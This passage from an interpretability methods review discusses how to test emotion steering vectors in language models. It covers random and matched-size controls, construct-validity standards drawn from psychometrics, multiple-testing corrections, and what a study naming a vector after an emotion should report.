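Khan and colleagues compared their Reddit-based emotion vectors with random directions. They tested how steering with the vectors affects whether the two small Qwen models classify text as positive or negative. For the main test, they used the valence vector, which contrasts their four positive emotions with their four negative ones.

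At one layer, they added the valence vector to the activation of every token in the text, scaled to 1, 2.5 or 5% of the activation's length. They then subtracted it instead. The outcome was the sentiment margin $M$, the log-probability of the answer "positive" minus that of "negative", and the response was

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{added}} - M_{\text{subtracted}}}{2}$$

They repeated the procedure with 50 random directions, and with a sentiment vector, the difference in means between positive and negative texts. At 5%, the responses were:

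| Model and test set | Raw valence vector | Cleaned valence vector | Sentiment vector | Random, median | Random, largest of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 3B, film reviews | 0.34 | 1.21 | 2.33 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 3B, tweets | 0.28 | 1.21 | 1.31 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

The raw valence vector had a larger effect than the typical random direction, but never a larger effect than the strongest one. If the effects of random directions follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero, between 10% and 19% of random directions would have an effect at least as large as the raw vector's. The raw vector does push the margin the right way in all four settings, in proportion to its strength, and without the control a researcher might have reported only this.

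After neutral-text projection, the vector beat all 50 random directions in every setting, and at the same length it had 3.5 to 8 times the effect of the raw vector. This is likely because the projection removes a dominant neutral component. If that component hardly affects the answer but makes up most of the raw vector's length, the emotion component is small when the total length is fixed. The raw vector therefore failed the random control because it was a poor estimate of whatever emotional influence exists in these models, and its failure didn't show that emotion has no influence on them.

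Passing the control doesn't confirm that the vectors are named correctly either. On tweets, the sentiment vector was only slightly stronger than the cleaned valence vector. In the smaller model, the cleaned "joy" vector had a response of 0.37, close to the valence vector's 0.39, and "sadness" had −0.40. All eight emotion vectors changed the margin between "positive" and "negative" in the expected direction. But joy, love, excitement and gratitude should all move this margin the same way, so the result doesn't show whether any of those four vectors has the right name.

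### Removing equal numbers of dimensions

Khan and colleagues also removed the emotion vectors from the activations. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the emotion vectors, ablation replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - \beta\,QQ^\top h$$

where $\beta = 1$ removes the emotion part completely. The eight vectors add up to zero, because each is a contrast with the other seven, so they span only seven dimensions.

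Removing all seven emotion vectors lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.33 percentage points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one. Removing seven random dimensions lowered it by 0.78 and 0.46 points, respectively. The comparison is unfair, so the difference is less decisive than it looks.

Two ablations that remove the same number of dimensions can change an activation by different amounts. For the activation (3, 4), removing the first coordinate takes away 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length, while removing the second takes away 64%. Emotion vectors come from averages of real activations, so they tend to lie along directions where activations are large, while random directions mostly don't. The raw emotion dimensions contained 4.66% of the activations' squared length in the smaller model and 8.10% in the larger, compared with 0.77% and 0.35% for random dimensions. The emotion ablation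 therefore removed about 6 times as much squared length as the random ablation in the smaller model and about 23 times as much in the larger.

To correct this, Khan and colleagues weakened the emotion ablation until it changed the activations as much as the random one. They searched for the right $\beta$ separately for each text and each of 50 random sets of dimensions. Removing a fraction $\beta$ multiplies the squared length of the difference by $\beta^2$, so the $\beta$ expected from the averages is about $\sqrt{0.77/4.66} = 0.41$ in the smaller model and 0.21 in the larger.

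When the changes were matched in size, removing the emotion dimensions lowered the larger model's accuracy by 1.56 points, while removing random dimensions lowered it by 0.46. Dividing each accuracy loss by the squared change can't replace this experiment, because the loss doesn't grow in proportion to the squared change. For the larger model, the division gives 1.2 points per percent for the emotion dimensions and 1.3 for the random ones, which misleadingly suggests that emotion has no special role.

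The table shows how many more points of accuracy the models lost with emotion removal than with random removal of the same size. Each row comes from 600 texts.

| Model and test set | Extra loss, raw | Adjusted p | Extra loss, cleaned | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 2.39 | 0.002 | 2.23 | 0.001 |
| 3B, tweets | 1.10 | 0.042 | 1.19 | 0.048 |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
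| 3B, film reviews | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Matching reduced an apparent gap of about nine points to one or two. In a set of 600 tweets, 2.39 points is about 14 tweets and 1.10 points is about 7.

The p-values include the Holm correction, because eight comparisons give eight chances of a lucky result. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven, and so on. For the raw vectors in the larger model, the adjusted p-value on film reviews is 0.11. The correction multiplied the original p-value by four because it was the fifth smallest of the eight, so the original was about 0.028, which would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05 as a single test.

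No effect on film reviews remained significant after the correction. The effects on tweets did, but those for the larger model are borderline, because simultaneous confidence intervals from a different correction include zero. Khan and colleagues had also inspected the tweets before this analysis and call the result exploratory. The firmest finding is that removing the emotion dimensions affects the smaller model's classification of tweets more than an equally large random change does.

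### Sentiment as an alternative explanation

Matching the size of the random control does not make its directions comparable to the emotion directions. A random direction in a space of 896 or 2,048 dimensions will mostly involve features that have little to do with how one text differs from another. The emotion dimensions were bound to contain more relevant information, whatever they represent. A stricter control would shuffle the emotion labels among the Reddit comments, compute eight vectors from the shuffled labels, and remove those dimensions at the same size. Khan and colleagues also recommend controls that follow the structure of the data.

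Sentiment itself is the most obvious alternative explanation. Khan and colleagues measured what share of the sentiment vector $d$ lies within the emotion dimensions:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|QQ^\top d|^2}{|d|^2}$$

Coverage was between 41 and 67%, compared with about 1% or less for random dimensions. Emotion ablation therefore removes roughly half of the sentiment vector's squared length, and this alone could lower the accuracy of sentiment classification. Coverage was also higher on tweets (57 to 67%), where the extra losses were larger, than on film reviews (41 to 50%). This fits that explanation but is a hint at most, because there were only two test sets and they differ in many ways.

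The design would also allow a same-valence control for ablation. Of the seven dimensions, three distinguish the positive emotions from one another, three distinguish the negative ones, and one separates the two groups. A researcher could take the six within-group dimensions, remove any overlap with the sentiment vector, and ablate what remains. If the extra loss disappeared, then differences such as those between joy and gratitude, or between fear and disgust, did not contribute to it.

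Activations can also contain sentiment information that the model fails to use. Khan and colleagues trained one classifier on the sentiment margin alone and another on the margin plus the emotion scores. On tweets, adding the emotion scores raised accuracy for the smaller model from 85.88% to 92.14%, so the model had computed something relevant to sentiment that its answer did not reflect. When they applied the classifiers to Amazon reviews without retraining, the difference was much less consistent, ranging from a gain of 1.58 percentage points to a loss of 0.30.

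### Averages that hide reversals

Mean effects like those in the preference experiment can hide inputs on which steering does the opposite of what the researcher intended. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found this in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They used 40 datasets in which each question had two possible answers, one of which matched some behaviour or trait. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the difference between the two answers' scores. A positive slope meant steering worked.

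The slopes varied widely in every dataset. Every dataset contained questions with a negative slope, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect, and in several datasets almost half the questions had one. Suppose steering raises the score difference by 3 for 60% of questions and lowers it by 2 for the other 40%. The average effect is +1, so a bar chart of averages would make the vector look effective without showing that it lowered the score difference for 40% of questions.

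Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. Tan and colleagues computed each vector from 40% of a dataset, usually about 400 questions. Based on Braun's figures for datasets of this kind, vectors computed from that many examples should have a reliability above 0.9.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the matching answer was A or B, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. But steering still worked better for one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. The use of "Yes" and "No" also affected how well steering worked. These factors explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

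The preference experiment with Claude also labeled the options A and B. Asking every question in both orders keeps a general preference for one letter from affecting the Elo scores, but it would not show whether steering worked mainly when the steered activity was option A. A mean change of 212 points also does not show whether all the steered activities became more attractive. Reporting the change for each activity and each position would show both.

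Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors under new prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked under the original prompt generally still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This matters for emotion vectors because researchers usually compute them from third-person stories and then apply them to conversations.

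Braun later found the same unevenness in further experiments and linked it to training examples that point in different directions. Collecting more examples or changing the type of prompt does not seem to solve the problem.

### Many directions with the same effect

Even a strong effect that passes every control doesn't identify a unique direction. For small interventions, the change in an output score is approximately

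$$\Delta M \approx g\cdot v$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Every vector with the same component along $g$ has the same effect, whatever else it contains.

In two dimensions, suppose a model's tendency to write a frightened reply depends on the sum of the two coordinates, so $g$ is (1, 1). The two "afraid" vectors from the earlier example are (2, 0), computed against calm stories, and (0, 2), computed against sad ones. Adding either one raises the sum by 2, so the steering experiment would confirm both, even though they are at right angles to each other.

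Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Alexander Turner reported an extreme case of this in a 2024 online post, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*. They started with a vector that made a small chat model write code, then searched for other vectors with a similar effect on the model's later layers, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these also made the model write code. Researchers who found any one of them first might have called it the model's "code" direction.

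The linear approximation can hardly explain 800 perpendicular vectors that all make the model write code. The squared cosines between $g$ and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so the typical cosine between $g$ and 800 of them is at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or 0.035, compared with 0.022 for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. Either the vectors were long enough for a tiny component along $g$ to matter, or the later layers turn many different disturbances into the same behaviour. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner searched for such vectors deliberately, so their result doesn't mean that a difference in means over stories would give an arbitrary one. But the researchers could not tell from whether the model wrote code which of the 800 directions it normally uses.

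The same reasoning applies to imprecise vectors. For an $r$ of 36, a vector from nine stories has a cosine of about 0.45 with the true vector, so at the same length it has about 45% of the true vector's effect. If the true vector had a response of 0.39, like the cleaned valence vector in the smaller Qwen model on tweets, the noisy one would have an expected response of about 0.18, three times that of the median random direction. The researcher would probably see a clear effect in the expected direction even though the vector is mostly noise.

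## Measurement standards for naming a vector after one emotion

A vector can sort stories correctly and change a model's answers without representing the emotion it is named after. Psychologists had a similar problem in the 1950s with tests of traits such as anxiety or rigidity, because they could not observe the traits directly to check the scores. Nobody can directly observe whatever a model uses to represent fear either, so the standards psychologists developed transfer fairly well to emotion vectors.

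### Reliability and construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs no interpretation of the test. But a psychologist who says it measures proneness to anxiety has to consider alternatives, such as that it measures academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale would support the anxiety interpretation, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims would count against the ambition one. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence of this kind supports an interpretation of the scores.

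The claim that this vector represents fear is like the statement about anxiety, and it requires evidence about what else could produce the scores. The claim that the vector sorts frightened stories from other stories is like the statement about sweating.

Cronbach and Meehl thought researchers should estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (the square of 0.40) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test correlates at 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 36%. Similarly, if desperation is defined as independent of message length, and an emotion vector's "desperate" scores correlate at 0.40 with length, at least 16% of their reliable variance is irrelevant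 to desperation.

Estimating the size of a difference matters most when the corpus is large, because even trivial differences are then statistically detectable. Hollowell resampled 1,200 stories per emotion in six Gemma 2 models and compared the resulting tables of cosines between the vectors for 171 emotions. For each model, 95% of the pairs of resampled tables had a similarity of at least 0.9976. The differences between models were larger than this noise, but Hollowell concluded that all six have nearly the same table.

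Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. Most real comparisons fall between the two. Comparing two halves of one story corpus is close to a pure test of reliability. Comparing stories with dialogues by the same writer model is closer to a test of validity, but both sets of text still share the model's writing habits.

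Campbell and Fiske also require discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure doesn't correlate too highly with measures of other traits. One of their examples is a 1937 study that measured animals' drives with an obstruction box and an activity wheel. The two measures of hunger correlated at 0.48. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as high as the reliabilities of the two wheel measures (0.83 and 0.92). A researcher with only the wheel would have had two very reliable measures but no evidence that they measured different drives. Researchers need at least two traits and two methods to detect this problem.

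### Construct validity in recent interpretability research

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, applies the discriminant requirement to scores computed from a language model's activations, and begins with a short argument that accuracy can't settle what a score measures. Let $T$ be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest, and let $N$ do the same for a nuisance, a property that the score should ignore. Compare the scores

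$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + 0.5\,N$$

Under $s_2$, every text with the concept scores at least 1 and every other text scores at most 0.5. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but $s_2$ also changes when only the nuisance changes.

Klein then measured the size of this effect. In one experiment, the concept was a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was the opinion of the food. The two agreed in 90% of the training reviews. Klein computed vectors using many methods and layers, then examined those whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best. In a Qwen model, rewriting only the comments about food moved these vectors' "service" scores by 54 to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. In a Gemma model, the range was 25 to 63%.

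The most accurate vectors also responded fully when someone rewrote the comments about service. Testing only whether a "desperate" vector rises when a character becomes desperate would therefore not show whether it also rises when a character is merely in a hurry.

The correlation in the training texts caused most of the problem. With uncorrelated training texts, the best vectors in the Qwen model moved by only 2 to 28% of the gap. Klein also tested a nuisance with no natural connection to the concept, which was whether Amazon reviewers referred to themselves. When the training texts linked self-reference to negative reviews, adding or removing it typically moved the sentiment score by 12 to 17% of the gap. An arbitrary habit of the story writer could enter an emotion vector in the same way.

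Klein's easiest remedy is to choose between equally accurate vectors by testing them on texts that contain the concept or the nuisance but not both. For "desperate", these would include desperate people who take their time and hurried people who feel fine. In the restaurant experiment with Qwen, choosing this way lowered the average effect of food comments from 69 to 54% of the gap. When the candidates also included vectors with the nuisance projected out, the effect fell to 34%, and the AUROC dropped by only 0.007. However, researchers have to name a nuisance before they can test for it, and Klein relied on two language models to check that the edits changed nothing else.

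*Probing the Probes* (2025) trained classifiers to exploit spurious correlations, and they were almost as accurate as ordinary ones, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a classifier has learned its concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tests each classifier on every concept, so readers can compare its accuracy on its own concept with its accuracy on the others. A table of these scores for 171 emotion vectors would have 29,241 cells, and the cells for near-synonyms would matter most.

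Other papers turn the psychological standards into general procedures. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) proposes a protocol for measures based on text embeddings. It requires researchers to show that scores vary because of the intended concept and not topic, style or length. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to 56 AI benchmarks to check whether benchmarks for the same ability rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different abilities do.

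*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for formal hypothesis testing. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on a system that can't contain the claimed mechanism, such as a network with random weights, and reporting the real result only in comparison with the result from that system.

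A control has to test the claim being made about the vector. Randomly rotating the activations, one control the paper suggests, can't test whether a vector separates emotions, because all the cosines and scores stay the same once the vectors are recomputed. Randomizing the layers but keeping the trained word embeddings would be more useful, because it would show how much of the result requires the model to process the text.

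*The Dead Salmons* also answers the objection that better interpretability methods will solve these problems without more statistics. It replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical. Another objection is that methods should be judged by their usefulness. That is reasonable for an engineer who only wants calmer replies, but a benchmark score without a control can still be an artefact, and a useful vector can still have the wrong name. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

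A harder objection is that people may not agree on what "desperate" means. Cronbach and Meehl note that if one psychologist counts only open assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one and not the other that a test measures aggression. Similarly, readers who think of desperation as a situation might accept the name "desperate" for a vector that responds to a lack of options, while readers who think of it as a feeling might reject it. Researchers can't resolve this with more data, but they can state their definition before testing.

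### Five claims and the results that would defeat them

The claims that researchers make about an emotion vector differ in strength, and each has its own test.

| Claim | Required test | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The direction is stable across samples | Compare vectors from separate stories, topics and comparison texts | Reliability is too low for the intended use, or shuffled labels give a similar value |
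| 2. It separates the labelled stories | Score stories on topics that played no part in computing it | The AUROC is close to 0.5 |
| 3. It works on independent text | Score text by other writers and in other formats, with labels from people who haven't seen the scores | The AUROC falls to about 0.5 |
| 4. It separates the emotion from its nearest neighbours and from valence, arousal, topic and style | Score matched texts that differ in one of these properties at a time | A similar emotion's vector does as well, or changing only a nuisance moves the score about as much as changing the emotion |
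| 5. It affects behaviour more than matched controls do | Steer or ablate with the vector and with equally large controls, including some of equal valence and arousal | A control has the same effect |

The claims become more ambitious down the table, but passing a later test doesn't make up for failing an earlier one. Vectors estimated from eight stories can sort new stories well even though two such vectors have little similarity, and a vector that is mostly noise can still steer the model. Calling a vector "desperate" requires support for the fourth claim, and saying that desperation drives the model's behaviour requires support for the fifth as well.

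Word associations can be enough to pass the second test. *World Properties without World Models* used averages of static word vectors to classify stories that were each about one of 12 emotions but didn't name it. On new topics, these averages had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. The word vector for the emotion's name, which needs no training stories, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. Researchers who claim that a model does more than associate words should show that its activations beat this static word-vector baseline.

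Independence is also a matter of degree in the third test. Scherbakov and colleagues computed vectors from one model's stories, tested them on another's, and got a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998. They acknowledge that this shows generalization only within synthetic stories, so they also searched real chats and web pages. For each side of every concept pair, they took the 128 texts with the strongest scores and had a language model check whether the highlighted passages expressed the concept.

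Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each of three models, and about 99% had at least 16. But 16 out of 128 is only one in eight, which is a weak standard. Between 920 and 953 pairs had at least 64 confirmed examples. This is better evidence, but it still covers only the strongest scores.

For the fourth claim, a low cosine with a similar emotion isn't enough, because subtracting the comparison set can produce it. *World Properties without World Models* discusses a "pain" direction that Tagliabue and colleagues computed by subtracting a comparison set that included frightening sentences. Its cosine with a fear direction was only 0.12. When the researchers used a common neutral baseline instead, the cosine rose to 0.58. Comparing scores on matched texts is a more direct test.

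The fifth claim is causal. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, recommends that researchers name the assumptions behind such a claim, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. Attributing the effect of steering with a "desperate" vector to desperation assumes that nothing else in the vector affects the behaviour. Researchers can test this assumption with controls of equal valence and arousal.

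The right threshold depends on how the vector will be used. A map of how 171 emotions range from pleasant to unpleasant can be accurate even if each vector has a reliability of 0.2. A developer who wants to pause an AI agent whenever its "desperate" score is high needs a low rate of false alarms on the agent's ordinary work. If the developer would also pause a panicked agent, the vector doesn't need to separate desperation from panic, and "distress" would be a more accurate name for the monitor.

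Errors do more harm when people rely on the results for safety. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. An exploratory study can stop after the first or second claim, provided its title and abstract don't suggest the fourth.

### "Desperate" and "panicked" in stories and dialogues

Suppose a researcher estimates vectors for "desperate" and "panicked", first from stories and then from dialogues. Each of the four vectors has a reliability of 0.57. The table shows the cosines between them, with reliabilities in brackets.

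| | Desperate, stories | Panicked, stories | Desperate, dialogues | Panicked, dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate, stories | (0.57) | | | |
| Panicked, stories | 0.70 | (0.57) | | |
| Desperate, dialogues | 0.55 | $c$ | (0.57) | |
| Panicked, dialogues | $c$ | 0.55 | 0.70 | (0.57) |

The researcher has not yet measured the cosines marked $c$, which compare different emotions from different kinds of text.

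A cosine of 0.55 between the two "desperate" vectors may look mediocre, but a second set of stories of the same kind would have given only 0.57. Dividing by the reliability corrects for the noise:

$$\frac{0.55}{0.57} = 0.96$$

Apart from noise, stories and dialogues therefore give almost the same "desperate" direction, and likewise for "panicked". The same correction for the two emotions within one kind of text gives

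$$\frac{0.70}{0.57} = 1.23$$

No cosine can exceed 1, so something is wrong with this calculation. The correction assumes that the errors of the two vectors are unrelated. If the errors have a cosine of $s$ with each other, the observed cosine $c_{\text{obs}}$ depends on the true cosine $\rho$ and the reliability $R$ as follows:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \rho R + s\,(1-R)$$

Even if the true vectors were identical ($\rho = 1$), an observed cosine of 0.70 would require an $s$ of 0.30, so the "desperate" and "panicked" vectors must share some of their random error. The researcher may have used the same few topics for both emotions or subtracted the same small comparison set from both. If the comparison set is as small and as varied as each set of emotional stories, $s$ is 0.5 and the true cosine is 0.85. If all the error is shared, the true cosine is 0.47.

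The true vectors could therefore be identical or quite different, so the researcher has not shown that either is specific to its emotion. The 0.96 isn't evidence of specificity either, because a vector for general distress would also be nearly the same in stories and dialogues.

The reliability estimate could also be wrong. If the split-half cosine used to calculate it had been 0.50 instead of 0.40, the reliability would be 0.67 and the second result would be 1.05, which is still impossible. Chance could produce a result slightly above 1, but 1.23 is more likely to come from shared error.

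A result below 1 wouldn't rule out a confound that both emotions share, such as trembling hands. Such a confound would raise both the reliability and the cosine between the emotions, so the corrected value would stay at or below 1.

The most useful next step is to measure $c$ using different topics and comparison texts for the stories than for the dialogues, so that the errors are independent. Campbell and Fiske's minimum requirement is that the cosine for the same emotion, 0.55, is higher than $c$. A $c$ of 0.54 would meet this requirement, but the two names would describe practically the same vector. If $c$ were 0.40, the corrected cosine between the emotions would be 0.70, well below the 0.96 for one emotion across both kinds of text. The researcher should resample topics to get an interval for the difference.

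*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports a case of shared error in a speech model, with emotion directions computed from ten speakers. When the directions came from different speakers, two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, and an "angry" and a "surprised" direction had a cosine of 0.60. Two "happy" directions had a cosine of 0.60, and a "happy" and a "surprised" direction had 0.59. "Sad" was much more distinct, since the cosine between two "sad" directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine between "sad" and the nearest other emotion.

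The emotions looked more similar when all the directions came from the same ten speakers. The paper attributes about a third of the apparent similarity to the shared voices, but some of that third may be noise, because each half had only five speakers. The margins also separated the emotions for which steering reached its target from those for which it didn't.

Two methods sometimes produce vectors in different coordinates, for example when the vectors come from two models. The cosine between the vectors is then meaningless until researchers align the two spaces. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* finds the best rotation for five of six emotions, applies it to the sixth, and compares the match with the result for shuffled emotion names. If researchers fitted the rotation to all six, the match would only measure how well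 the rotation fits the pairs used to find it.

### Testing many emotions, layers and prompts

Suppose a researcher tests whether each of 171 emotion vectors affects some behaviour, using the usual 5% significance level. If none of them has any effect, about 8.6 will appear significant on average (171 × 0.05). Testing each vector at 14 layers with three prompts raises the number of tests to 7,182 and the expected number of false positives to about 359.

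Similar emotions have similar vectors, so false positives tend to occur together. "Afraid", "scared" and "terrified" might all pass a test because of the same chance pattern in the data, and readers could mistake this for three independent confirmations.

*The Dead Salmons* ran BERT, a language model, with random weights on 300 film-review sentences and correlated each principal component at each layer with whether the sentence was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, although the model had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests would remove this artefact. The paper considers it the easy case, because other effects in random networks are much larger than chance and would survive a correction.

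Searching for the best layer also exaggerates the size of an effect. Suppose the frightened version scores higher on the vector at a true rate of 60% of matched pairs at every layer. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the best of 30 independent layers would reach about 70% by luck. The exaggeration is smaller in real models because neighbouring layers give similar results. Testing the chosen layer on new pairs removes this bias and returns the expected rate to 60%.

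The simplest remedy is to choose the test in advance. A researcher who specifies "desperate", the layer, the prompt and the pass mark before seeing any results has only one test to pass and doesn't need to correct for 171 tests. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting numerical pass marks before the analysis keeps researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. The weaker claim may still be worth reporting, as long as the researcher also reports the failure. A pass mark set in advance can still be poorly chosen, so the researcher should explain how it follows from the vector's intended use.

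When researchers can't choose one emotion in advance, they can explore on one set of texts and test the few best candidates on another. The second set should cover new topics, because new stories on the old topics can reproduce a chance result from the first set.

The last remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At a level of 0.05 with 171 emotions, each p-value has to be below about 0.00029. *The Dead Salmons* notes that 20 random controls are enough for a p-value below 0.05, which is true for a single test. With the correction, a label-shuffling test needs at least 3,419 shuffles. A thousand shuffles can't give a p-value below about 0.001, so no emotion could pass the corrected test, however strong its effect.

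A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. In the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the researcher sorts the p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05\,k/171$. For $k = 20$ the limit is 0.0058, so a 20th smallest p-value of 0.005 passes. If no later p-value passes, the researcher reports the 20 emotions with the smallest p-values and expects at most about one of them to be a false positive. This method suits a survey of many emotions better than a strong claim about one.

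*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, suggests that statisticians develop methods for screening thousands of neurons. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) already controls the false discovery rate for sparse autoencoder features. It says that researchers can report that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries are false. That is slightly too strong, because the method limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, and the share in any one study can be higher.

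### What to report

A study that names a vector after one emotion should report:

- which of the five claims it makes, and its definition of the emotion
- the writer of the stories, the number of stories and topics, and the comparison set
- the model, the layer, the token positions and any projection, and how the researchers chose them
- the reliability, and which texts the compared samples had in common
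- results on independent text, next to those for a word-based baseline and for the vectors of the most similar emotions
- the effect of changing valence, arousal, topic and style separately
- for causal claims, the size of each intervention and the effects of the matched controls
- how many emotions, layers and prompts the researchers tried, which tests they fixed in advance, and which ones failed

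A study with nine stories per emotion could meet this standard by making a modest claim. For example, it could report that its "desperate" vector has a reliability of 0.2 and separates desperate from calm stories on new topics, but has not been tested for whether it separates desperation from panic.
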